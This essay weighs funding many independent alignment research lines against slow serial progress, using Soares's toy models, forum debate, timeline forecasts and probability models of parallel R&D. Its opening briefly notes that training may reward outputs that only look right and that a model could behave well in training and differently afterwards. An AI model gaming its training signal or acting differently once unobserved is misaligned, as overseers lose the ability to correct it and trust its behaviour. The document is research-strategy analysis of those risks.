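# Funding many independent lines of alignment research to guard against slow serial progress

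## The argument for many parallel research bets

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and to keep pursuing them as it becomes more capable. Developers now train models largely by rewarding the outputs that human or AI judges prefer. This works fairly well when the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. It gives much less assurance when they cannot follow a system's plans, because training may then reward whatever looks right, and because a model could behave well during training and differently afterwards. No existing method reliably rules out either failure. If a developer builds AI able to cause a catastrophe before researchers find such a method, there may be no chance to try again.

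Researchers disagree about how to solve alignment. A funder with a limited budget and an unknown number of years to spend it has to choose between assigning many people to a few approaches and assigning a few people to each of many. The case for spreading the money starts from the claim that some research advances step by step, so a large team on one approach may finish only slightly sooner than a small one.

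A *line of research* is one sustained attempt at alignment built on its own central idea or assumption. A *bet* is a decision to fund a line whose success is uncertain. *Serial time* is the calendar time a line needs, however many people work on it, because each step must wait for the one before. A line's *minimum serial time* is the shortest calendar time in which it could succeed. The *deadline* is the date by which humanity needs a solution, usually when AI able to cause a catastrophe arrives. Researchers *stack*, in Nate Soares's term, when adding more of them shortens the same job in proportion to their number. If they stack perfectly, four times as many researchers finish in a quarter of the time.

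### Serial time

The worry about serial time is older than today's language models. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) guessed that work on "friendly AI", an early name for safe and beneficial AI, would be more mathematical and depend more on insight than work on unsafe AI, which people could cobble together from many pieces. Adding researchers would then speed up unsafe AI more. Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth was good news because it would push the deadline back.

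Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, illustrated the idea with numbers in 2022. In his example, aligning an AI of roughly human ability takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought a more realistic version was 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years.) The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each. The four can be worked on at the same time, but the steps within each must be done in order, so none can be finished in under 25 years.

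The whole job therefore takes 25 years for the serial part or however long the 900 person-years of parallel work take, whichever is longer. Adding people shortens only the parallel work. With four people on the serial part, the job takes 25 years whether 180 or 18,000 people work on the parallel part. If AI arrives in 26 years, the researchers finish a year early. If it arrives in 24, all four serial pieces are a year short of completion, and because success in the model requires all four, the finished parallel work does not help.

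Soares aimed this at a common defence of capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful), which holds that a project does good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In the toy model, a project that completed the entire parallel part but brought AI forward by two years, from 26 to 24, would be fatal. Soares also did not expect a late influx of researchers to make up the lost time. Many more people may want to work on alignment once they can see a human-level AI, but they would add researcher-years rather than calendar time, and Soares expected only a handful of calendar years to remain by then.

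Soares's clearest example of parallel work is observing an AI system that already exists. With decent tools for looking inside it, many people could study different parts of its cognition at once. His clearest example of serial work is theory, such as understanding minds and optimization in general or finding the right concepts for thinking about them. He placed most current alignment research between the two and offered a rule of thumb that work is more parallel the closer it stays to the behaviour of present systems. He based his view that theory is slow on the history of mathematics and physics. Fields there often develop around subtly wrong concepts, he argued, until a new generation learns the unfinished framework well enough to see its faults and is young enough to replace it. A field that has to go through that cycle three times will not finish in five years, however much funding it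 has.

Commenters on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, objected that the examples came from theoretical physics and pure mathematics, which are about the most serial of human activities. They said engineering is much easier to do in parallel, and one pointed to how fast technology advances in wartime. Another participant answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody could say even in principle what solving it would involve, and large teams become useful only after someone has worked that out. Other commenters doubted that anyone needs a complete theory. They argued that if rougher methods are enough to align systems about as capable as people, those systems could help align their successors, and the 25-year pieces might not be needed at all.

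The historical evidence is thin on both sides. Soares interpreted how certain sciences developed without counting cases, and the 25-year figure is an illustration that he called optimistic.

On its own, the 2022 model gives no reason to fund many lines of research. All four serial pieces are necessary in it, so it makes sense to start them as early as possible and preserve the time available for them. The case for many bets instead assumes that several lines each aim at a complete solution and that success in any one would be enough.

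### Why leading researchers may not stack

Soares wrote in 2023 that whenever a skilled newcomer arrives with the vision to lead research, the newcomer sets off in a new direction. He named five research leaders, among them Yudkowsky, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, and saw almost no way in which one's work sped up another's. He thought a leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem in a similar way, and might go about twice as fast with good support staff. He had also tried and failed several times to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction.

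Soares's explanation was that the space of possible approaches is very large and few people have an intuition strong enough to guide them through it. Each new person who does have one will probably have a different one. He did not think anyone was making a mistake, and he thought many sciences had begun this way, but it still worried him. He illustrated the worry with a second toy model, in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that path. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, no matter how many more leaders are recruited.

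Soares conceded that real paths differ in length, so adding people shortens the expected wait at least a little, though perhaps not by much and not in proportion to their number. He also raised the more pessimistic possibility that the paths that work are visible only to later generations, who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts.

The claim that leaders do not stack rests on Soares's own judgment of five people and on his attempts at MIRI. One commenter attributed what he saw to incentives instead, arguing that academic researchers have to build on earlier work because reviewers reject reinventions, while the alignment forums reward people for formalizing their own ideas afresh. If so, a funder could change the pattern by changing the incentives.

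In a separate thread on how to parallelize theoretical work, Nathan Helm-Burger suspected that the explanation was the field's small size. Drawing on experience in academia, Helm-Burger put the chance that two competent researchers frame a new problem the same way, and get on well enough to make each other more productive, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Ten leaders form only 45 pairs, so most likely none would match. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about the same time, counted roughly 300 alignment researchers. They form nearly 45,000 pairs, and at Helm-Burger's odds between 45 and 224 of those pairs would work well together if they met. The odds are one person's impression, but they show how leaders could fail to make each other more productive in a small field and begin to do so in a larger one.

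However, one researcher has said that people converge the longer they stay in the field, and that three established figures who began from very different places all ended up asking what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. If leaders converge like this, some of their work may eventually build on each other's. There would also be fewer truly different lines of research than people leading them.

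### The case for going wide

Several people who replied to Soares in 2023 accepted that researchers' efforts do not stack but disputed how much this matters. The most direct commenter called it only slightly bad, arguing that the 30-year model leaves out the main benefit of variety in research.

1. Humanity needs a solution to alignment before the deadline, and one working solution is enough.
2. Once a line has a capable leader, extra people speed it up only a little.
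3. Most lines lead nowhere, and nobody knows which until someone has gone and checked.
4. The lines that do work differ in length, and some of them are short enough to finish before the deadline.
5. A new line therefore adds more to the chance that at least one line succeeds in time than the same people would add by joining an existing line.
6. So funders should first spread new people and money over many different lines, and concentrate later on the ones that look promising.

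Helm-Burger proposed forming a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and expected perhaps 1% of them to succeed. At those odds, a hundred teams would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, provided that their outcomes were independent.

Some commenters thought that funding many lines of research would do more than raise the chance that one succeeds. Even a failed line maps part of the problem, so later researchers can read in a week what would have taken them a year to find out, and can start closer to a solution. Teams that reach a dead end early can also move to lines that are doing better. And if research talent is concentrated in rare outliers, the field's best researchers have probably not yet been found, since fewer than 500 people have ever tried working in it.

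The number of research lines also depends on what funders will pay for. One commenter reported that most would-be alignment researchers have their own ideas but believe, probably correctly, that they must fit into somebody else's agenda to earn a living.

An earlier argument reaches a similar policy without any premise about serial time. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, started from uncertainty about what advanced AI will look like. Some groups expect it to resemble present systems, so they run experiments on those. Others do not, and they try to derive safety properties from first principles. Since nobody knows which assumption is right, Krakovna wanted teams working under each. A funder can therefore judge a new line of research by whether it covers a reasonable assumption that nobody else is exploring. Krakovna valued MIRI's controversial research for this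 reason. This test also corrects a weakness in the numbered argument, which can tempt a funder to count ten teams as ten bets when they share one assumption and are closer to a single bet.

One commenter in the 2023 discussion opposed spreading effort across many lines of research. With powerful AI so near, the commenter argued, researchers should stop trying to solve alignment separately, strengthen existing approaches and persuade the leading AI companies to use them. The commenter thought any rigorous approach would make a good outcome somewhat more likely if a company applied it, and so did not expect one line to succeed and the rest to fail. On that view, the first premise is wrong, and the neglected work is getting methods adopted.

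The most important qualification came from a commenter who favoured breadth. This person had simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few results dwarf all the others, and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of draws. But the commenter noted that Soares's point still holds if every bet needs some minimum time to pay off. Another participant offered a formula under which 30 independent lines, each taking 30 years on average, would produce a first success after one year on average. That formula assumes a line can succeed at any moment after it begins, which is impossible if the work requires a minimum amount of serial time.

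The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Funding more lines makes it more likely that one of them is short, but it doesn't shorten any of them. If the shortest workable line needs ten years and the deadline is five years away, funding a thousand lines is no better than funding one. But if the shortest needs only three years, funding many lines may be the best way to find it.

### How long the deadline may be

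Forecasts of the deadline moved sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

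Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI itself. They translate this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%. They describe their explanation for this bad miss as highly preliminary. But most of the simpler extrapolations in the update, which don't depend on the full model, also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

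Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures update. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI systems improving their successors would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep finding large efficiencies in AI research while the supply of computing power stays roughly fixed.

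These forecasts concern different events, and a research line's deadline depends on which event is used. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several dates, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Anyone who agrees has to treat the arrival of that system as the deadline, even if the catastrophe itself would come later.

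Soares's illustrative figures fit none of these dates. A line that begins in December 2026 and needs 25 years ends in 2051, and Erdil's median leaves only about 14 years. Lines that began years ago have a better chance of finishing in time because part of their serial work is already done. The AI systems now speeding up AI development may also speed up the serial steps of alignment research, so that a step that used to take a person a year takes a few weeks. Without that speedup, the argument for funding many lines covers only those that could produce results within about a year if the deadline is 2027, but many more if it is near 2040.

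Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and equally against plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later. This favours funding shorter and longer lines of research at the same time, rather than planning around one date.

### Three objections

Even with enough time, the argument for many bets could fail in three ways. First, the lines may share an assumption and fail together. Soares suggested this in July 2022, when he reviewed a series of prominent proposals and concluded that nearly all of them passed over the same problem, how to keep an AI aligned through a sudden jump in its capabilities. Second, researchers may be unable to tell which line has worked, because a method that fails only on very capable AI can pass every test they can run beforehand. Third, experienced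 mentors are scarce, so spreading them over many lines may leave each line with too little guidance to make progress.

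## What extra lines of research can do before a deadline

We assume for now that the lines are independent, that anyone can recognise a working solution, and that every line has the people it needs. An extra line can then raise the probability of a solution before the deadline by anything from a great deal to nothing, depending mostly on how much the time to a solution varies between lines. Nobody has measured that variation for alignment, or how likely a line is to succeed at all, so the probabilities and durations in the calculations are illustrations.

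### The chance that at least one line succeeds

Let p be the chance that one line reaches a solution by the deadline, and n the number of lines. A single line fails with chance 1 − p. If the lines are independent, all of them fail with chance (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each line has an independent 5% chance of succeeding before the deadline, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten lines, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty. Each new line adds less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the others fail. The eleventh line adds 3 percentage points and the fifty-first adds 0.4.

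If each independent line of research has a 5% chance of succeeding, a funder needs 59 lines for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist F. M. Scherer (2011) reports a similar total for projects that run in successive waves. For the same odds, the cheapest schedule over six periods starts 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects, or 60 in all. Waves save money because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. But if each project takes a year, the full schedule takes six years, and a funder with only one year left has to start all 59 lines at once.

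When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on n times p. Twenty lines at 5% and a hundred at 1% give nearly the same chance, 64% and 63%. Splitting teams therefore helps only if each team's chance of success falls proportionally less than its size. Ten teams with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of at least one success. If a funder splits them into twenty half-sized teams and each has half the chance, the total stays at about 40%. If adding researchers to a team brings diminishing returns, a half-sized team might keep a 4% chance, which would raise the total to 56%.

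The formula takes p as given, although p depends on the deadline. If F(t) is the chance that a single line succeeds within t years, the chance that at least one of n independent lines does so is 1 − (1 − F(t))^n. If a single line has no chance of succeeding by the deadline, this is zero however many lines are funded.

### When the first line finishes

In Soares's second toy model every line took 30 years. Keep 30 years as the average and change only how the durations vary.

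If every line takes exactly 30 years, the first of them finishes in year 30 however many there are, and extra lines save nothing.

At the other extreme, a line might have the same chance of succeeding in every month it runs. Its duration then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that it is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30), where e is about 2.718. The chance that all n lines are unfinished is that number to the nth power, or e^(−nt/30), which is also the formula for one line with an average duration of 30/n years. Ten lines therefore produce a first success after three years on average. With a deadline ten years away, one line has a 28% chance of succeeding in time, and ten lines have a 96% chance of at least one success.

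This leaves out any minimum serial time. Taken literally, it gives fifty new lines an 81% chance of solving alignment within a year.

Now give each line a minimum serial time. It needs 12 years of work before it can succeed at all, and after that it waits for a success that takes another 18 years on average and is equally likely in any month. The average is still 30 years. Extra lines shorten only the wait, so the first success comes after

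12 + 18/n

years on average, which is 13.8 years with ten lines and 12.2 with a hundred. If the deadline is ten years away, the chance of success is zero for any n. If it is 15 years away, lines have three years in which they can succeed, and the chance is 15% for one line and 81% for ten. Once ten lines are running, another ten bring the average first success forward by 0.9 years. Finding a way to cut one year from the minimum would do slightly more.

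Computer scientists have measured something close to both patterns. In *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) studied programs that search for a solution by making random choices, so the same program can solve the same puzzle quickly on one run and slowly on the next. They ran a program more than 600 times on each of three puzzles and fitted a probability distribution to the amount of work the runs took. They used this to predict how much sooner the first of n independent copies would finish, then checked the predictions by running up to 256 copies at once.

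One puzzle is to place marks on a grid so that no two pairs of marks have the same spacing and direction. The shortest run took 0.2% of the average number of steps, so Truchet and colleagues treated the minimum as zero and predicted a speed-up proportional to the number of copies. With 256 copies they measured a speed-up of about 290, and an earlier experiment had found proportional gains up to 8,192 processor cores. Another puzzle is to order 700 notes so that no interval between neighbours repeats. Its shortest run took 1.1% of the average, which limits the predicted speed-up to about 91, however many copies run. With 256 copies they predicted a speed-up of 67 and measured 48.

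Adding lines can speed up the first success, on average, by at most a factor of the average duration divided by the minimum. In the illustration with a 12-year minimum, the average is 30 years, so the limit is a factor of 2.5.

Estimating a minimum is hard even for these puzzles. Truchet and colleagues point out that a search could in principle land on the solution with its first random guess, which would make the true minimum zero, but runs that lucky are too rare to appear in the data. A funder of alignment research has no completed lines to estimate from. Like the puzzles, research may have no firm minimum, and a line may finish early only if several things all go unusually well.

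### Lines made of several stages

We can model that possibility by having a line of research pass through k stages in order, each with an exponentially distributed duration. The number of stages is a simple measure of the line's *serial depth*, meaning how many steps must happen one after another.

Some research steps probably have to happen in sequence, even when researchers are plentiful. Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) considers a world with enormous numbers of AI researchers. Training runs and experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets those researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

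Take five stages that last six years each on average, so that the whole line still averages 30. Let x = t/6, the number of average stage lengths that fit into t years. The chance that a line has finished all five stages within t years is

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24)

The five terms in the bracket, each multiplied by e^(−x), are the chances that the line has completed exactly zero, one, two, three or four stages. With ten years, one line has a 2.8% chance of success, compared with 28% when the whole line was a single exponential stage. The chance that at least one line succeeds is 24% with ten lines and 75% with fifty.

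| Duration of each line (average 30 years) | 10 years, 1 line | 10 years, 10 lines | 10 years, 50 lines | 15 years, 1 line | 15 years, 10 lines | 15 years, 50 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One exponential stage | 28% | 96% | over 99% | 39% | 99% | over 99% |
| 12 years, then an exponential wait averaging 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 81% | over 99% |
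| Five exponential stages averaging 6 each | 2.8% | 24% | 75% | 11% | 68% | over 99% |

A funder therefore learns very little from the average duration. If ten lines of research take 30 years on average and the deadline is ten years away, success could be nearly certain or impossible.

Extra lines do help in the five-stage case, but each further gain in speed costs more than the last. For times much shorter than an average stage, the chance that a given line has finished is close to (t/m)^k / k!, where m is the average length of a stage and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The power k appears because all k stages have to go quickly. The division by k! appears because they have to fit into the same t years one after another. Among n lines, the expected number that have finished is n times this chance, and the first success arrives at roughly the time when that number reaches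 one. Setting n × (t/m)^k / k! equal to 1 and solving for t gives

t ≈ m × (k!/n)^(1/k)

The time to the first success shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of research lines and k is the number of stages in each. Halving that time requires twice as many lines if there is one stage, and 2^5, or 32, times as many if there are five.

The factor approaches 32 only when n is very large. With fewer lines, a smaller increase is enough to halve the median time to a first success. In the five-stage illustration, that time is 28 years with one line, 13 years with ten, 7 with a hundred and 4 with a thousand. Halving the 13-year median takes about 14 times as many lines, and halving it again takes about 21 times as many as that.

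Extra time therefore raises the chance of success much more than extra lines of research do. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mathematics to estimate when intelligent life appears in the universe. In its model, life has to pass several "hard steps", each of which takes far longer on average than the time available. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T then grows as T^n. For research with five such steps, doubling the time available multiplies one line's chance by about 32, whereas doubling the number of lines at most doubles the overall chance.

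Six-year stages are not hard in this strict sense when the deadline is ten years away, but the imbalance is still large. Moving the deadline from ten years to twenty, or halving the length of every stage, raises one line's chance of success from 2.8% to 24%. Adding nine more lines would raise the overall chance by about as much. Ten lines at the doubled speed have a 94% chance. So if AI tools can speed up the serial steps, the gain could be much larger than from using the same tools to run more lines.

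A fixed delay in effect cuts the time available, as Hanson and colleagues note. If a new line of research spends its first two years hiring and raising money, its chance of finishing within ten years falls from 2.8% to 1.2%.

With a very large number of parallel attempts, one can finish a long series of slow steps early, as happens in cancer. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* reviews Armitage and Doll's model, in which a cell becomes malignant after acquiring k mutations one after another. If mutation rates are constant, the incidence of cancer at a given age is roughly proportional to the number of cells and to age raised to the power k − 1. Human cancers typically need six or seven mutations, each of which would take any particular cell much longer than a lifetime, according to Hanson and colleagues. About 40% of people develop cancer anyway because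 a human body has around 30 trillion cells, whereas alignment research has only a few hundred people.

Forecasts of the deadline differ widely, and the five-stage model supports very different funding decisions depending on which one is right. In the model, a new line has about one chance in a million of finishing within a year, and the chance that at least one of a thousand new lines finishes is about 0.1%. If the deadline is 14 years away, close to Ege Erdil's median for full automation, ten new lines have a 60% chance of producing at least one that finishes. Under a one-year deadline, a line with only two of its five stages left has a 1.2% chance of finishing in time, more than ten thousand times the chance of a new line. With fifty such lines, the chance that at least one finishes is 46%.

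### Shared steps and parts that must all succeed

Several lines of research may depend on the same earlier result, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings. If that result takes S years, the first success comes after S years plus the shortest time any line then needs to finish. Adding more lines can shorten this second period but not S.

If S is known and fixed, it acts like the 12-year minimum, but if it is uncertain, it limits the chance of success. Suppose all lines share the first of the five stages and only the other four are separate. With ten years available, ten lines have a 22% chance of success, compared with 24% for fully separate lines. Fifty lines have a 51% chance, compared with 75%. Adding more lines can't raise the chance above 81%, which is the chance that the shared stage finishes within ten years.

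A shared stage reduces a large portfolio's chance of success much more than a small one's. With ten lines, the usual reason for failure is that none of them finishes its own four stages in time. With fifty, the shared stage is the main obstacle, and a funder would do better to start several independent attempts at it than to add more lines. If the time to complete that stage is exponentially distributed with a mean of six years, three attempts produce a first success after two years on average, and they raise the ceiling on the portfolio's chance of success from 81% to 99%.

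The expected wait is much longer when a solution has several parts that must all succeed, as with the four serial pieces in Soares's first model, because the job isn't done until the slowest part is. If each of four parts takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 30 years, the first to finish takes 7.5 years on average. The second takes another 10, the third another 15 and the last another 30, for a total of 62.5 years.

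When a solution has several parts, funding several lines for each part helps, but the chance of completing the solution is the product of the chances for each part. If forty lines each have a 5% chance of success and any one success would be a complete solution, the overall chance is 87%. If the solution has four parts and ten lines work on each, every part has a 40% chance and the whole has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.6%. Raising the overall chance to 95% would take 86 lines per part, or 344 in total, compared with 59 when one success is enough.

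Where the next line goes also matters more. Suppose three of the parts have ten lines each and the fourth has one. A second line on the fourth part nearly doubles the chance of a complete solution, while an eleventh line on any of the others raises it by about 7%. The case for funding whatever nobody else is funding is therefore much stronger here than when any line could succeed alone, provided the funder knows what the parts are.

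### Heavy-tailed results

One reply to Soares was that the best of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution improves roughly in proportion to the number of draws. For some distributions this is right. In a power-law distribution, the chance that a single draw exceeds a value x falls as x^(−(α−1)), where α is a number that sets how heavy the tail is, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The largest of n draws will usually be near the value that a single draw exceeds with chance 1/n. Setting the two equal shows that the largest draw grows as

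n^(1/(α−1))

and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same growth for its average. If α is 2.1, ten times as many draws make the best result about eight times as large, which is close to proportional. If α is 3, they make it about three times as large. (At α = 2 or below the average is infinite, and the calculation needs more care.)

Innovation has very uneven payoffs. Scherer cites samples in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve, usually fits best. Scherer generated forty sets of a hundred payoffs from such a distribution, with an average payoff of about $7,000. The largest payoff in a set ranged from $58,000 to more than a million dollars. With a distribution like that, going from a hundred draws to a thousand typically makes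 the largest payoff five to six times as large. The gain is less than proportional, but it is still a strong argument for making many draws.

However, that argument is about how good the best result is, while the worry about serial time is about when the result arrives. How soon the first line finishes depends on how many lines are unusually short. The size of the largest payoffs does not affect that unless a line's payoff is related to its length.

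A better idea might also be quicker to work out. If the time a line of research takes were inversely proportional to the quality of its idea, and quality had a heavy tail with α near 2, then doubling the number of lines would nearly halve the time to the first success. I expect that to hold for only part of the work, since a brilliant idea can spare researchers years of wrong turns but does not make a long experiment run faster. The work that a better idea cannot shorten sets a minimum on the total time.

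It is also unclear whether an alignment result that is twice as good is worth twice as much. If a method either keeps a very capable AI under control or doesn't, what matters is whether at least one line of research produces a good enough method in time. For n independent lines, the chance of that is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single line succeeds in time.

### Lines that fail together

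Multiplying failure chances is legitimate only if the lines fail independently. Suppose instead that with chance c a common cause makes every line fail, for instance because they all rely on the same false assumption. Otherwise, the lines succeed or fail independently. To keep each line's overall chance at p, its chance when the common cause is absent has to be p/(1 − c). The chance of at least one success becomes

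(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))^n)

If p stays at 0.05 and c is 0.4, each line has an 8.3% chance of success when the common cause is absent and none when it is present, which still averages to 5%. The chance that at least one line succeeds is then 35% with ten lines, compared with 40% if the lines were independent. With fifty lines it is 59% instead of 92%, and adding more lines cannot raise it above 60%.

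Fifty of these lines are worth about 17.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth about 18. A funder who looked only at each line's prospects would miss this limit, since every line still has a 5% chance of succeeding.

Extra lines help more if the common cause does not affect them. Adding ten more lines to fifty that share the cause raises the chance that at least one succeeds by less than half a percentage point. Adding a single independent line with the same 5% chance of success raises it by 2 points, enough to pass the 60% ceiling, and adding ten independent lines raises it to 76%. Dividing the original fifty lines into five groups of ten also helps if each group has its own separate 40% risk of failing as a whole. The chance that at least one line succeeds is then 88%, close to the 92% for fifty fully independent lines.

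Engineers meet this problem when they install several copies of a safety component and one event disables all of them. A common measure is the beta factor, the share of a component's failure rate that comes from events affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) sets 31 models of failure to the same beta factor to compare repair policies. In the research illustration, the corresponding share is 0.4 out of a total failure chance of 0.95, or 42%. Engineers can estimate the beta factor from records of real breakdowns, but alignment research has no comparable record.

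The 60% ceiling also assumes that the common cause ruins every line. Lagos and Ávila include models in which a shock disables only some of the components. If a false assumption had an 80% chance of ruining each line, fifty lines would have an 80% chance of at least one success, because a few could survive by luck or by relying on the assumption less. Adding more lines would then keep raising the chance of success towards 100%, though slowly.

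Lines of research can also be correlated because of the people or machines doing the work. Scherer warns that parallel trials yield less when one organisation runs them all and favours certain broad technical approaches. Trammell similarly argues that copies of one AI model have highly correlated biases, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together. He expects that developers could eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, but considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation. A funder who assigned fifty lines of research to fifty copies of the same model might therefore get far fewer than fifty independent attempts.

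Even research lines that share no assumptions face the same problem, and nobody knows how hard it is. Language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, examined in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), show how much this can matter. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the basic formula implies. Averaged over all the problems, failure declines much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. This is because a single attempt has a minute chance of success on some problems, and these dominate the average once repeated attempts have solved the easier ones.

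Alignment is one problem, but a funder who does not know how hard it is has to average over the possibilities in the same way. Suppose that all lines have the same chance of success, p, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and that low values are more likely than high ones. One convenient distribution of this kind has density 19 × (1 − p)^18 and an average of 5%. Averaging (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n lines fail, over this distribution gives 19/(19 + n). Ten lines then have a 34% chance of at least one success, and fifty have a 72% chance. Reaching 95% takes 361 lines, about six times as many as if the funder knew that p was 5%.

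In this model, failures also lower the chance that the next line will succeed, because p is unknown and they are evidence that the problem is hard. After twenty failures, the chance for the twenty-first line falls from 5% to 2.5%. If p were known to be 5%, it would stay there regardless of earlier results.

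## Models of how many approaches to fund and when to drop them

The formulas for n lines of research leave out what each line costs and assume every line runs until it succeeds or time runs out. A funder can often do better by starting several lines, checking early results and continuing only the most promising line. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked out the basic arithmetic of this strategy in the late 1950s.

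### Nelson's aircraft

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing designs the Air Force should pay for when nobody can tell in advance which is best. Scherer retells Nelson's 1961 example, in which the Air Force wants one new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and the flights show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds n prototypes at once, picks a good one if there is one, and drops the rest.

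All n prototypes turn out poor with chance 0.6^n. The average cost in millions of dollars is therefore

10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n

and the average time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6^n.

On average, the project costs $90 million and takes 58 months with one prototype. A second prototype lowers these averages to $88 million and 50.8 months. It costs $10 million but reduces the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60% to 36%, and avoiding a poor design saves $50 million. A third prototype saves another 4.3 months but raises the average cost to $90.8 million.

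Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. With the other figures unchanged, a third prototype is worth building if a month of delay costs more than about $650,000, and a fourth if it costs more than about $2.2 million.

The plan costs little because the Air Force pays for several designs only during the inexpensive first stage. If a prototype cost more than $12 million, a second one would no longer pay for itself, though it might still be worth buying for the time it saved. Nelson therefore recommended parallel work most strongly when the advance sought is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

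### One design after another

Nelson compared only plans that build all their prototypes at the same time. Scherer pointed out that the Air Force could instead build one prototype, develop it if it is good, and otherwise drop it and build another. If the Air Force builds at most three this way and develops the third whatever its flights show, the average cost falls to $80.4 million. This is less than the cost of any of Nelson's plans, because 40% of the time the Air Force pays for only one prototype. But the average time rises to 65.7 months. If each month costs $1 million, the added time costs more than the sequence saves. The sequence beats Nelson's plans only if a month costs less than about $510,000.

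The two approaches also combine well. If the Air Force builds three prototypes at once, and three more if all of those are poor, the project costs $88.8 million and takes 45.7 months on average, which is cheaper and faster than Nelson's best plan. Even after three failures, dropping all three designs is better than finishing one of them, because starting again with three new ones costs $90.8 million and takes 46.5 months on average, while finishing a poor design costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

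Scherer found a similar pattern in a larger calculation. Each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If they can be spread over four years, the best plan is to run 66 a year until one succeeds, up to a total of 264. This raises the chance of success to 93% and the average length of the trials from 1 year to 1.9. Most of the extra profit comes from the second round, and a third and fourth add little. In an earlier version of this work, Scherer also found that choosing the right total number of trials mattered much more than scheduling them well.

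These results all assume that researchers learn nothing from a failure. Scherer found that the case for working in sequence is stronger if finishing one project improves the prospects of the next. In the aircraft example, if a poor first prototype teaches the designers enough to raise the chance that each later one is good from 40% to 60%, the three-step sequence averages $73.2 million and 59.7 months. Some of Soares's critics argued that failed lines of alignment research save later researchers years of work. If so, that is also a reason to start some lines later, once there are failures to learn from.

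Other kinds of learning favour working in parallel. Teams working at the same time may help one another, and Scherer thought this could even make a parallel plan cheaper than a very drawn-out sequence. Parallel work also gains when a second success adds value, as it could in alignment if developers practise *defence in depth*, which means using several safety methods at once so that one can still work when another fails.

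Scherer's calculations also depend on the trials being independent. Suppose three aircraft designs rely on the same untested idea, so all are good or all are poor. Building three prototypes then costs $110 million and takes 58 months on average. The Air Force would spend $20 million more than with one prototype and gain nothing.
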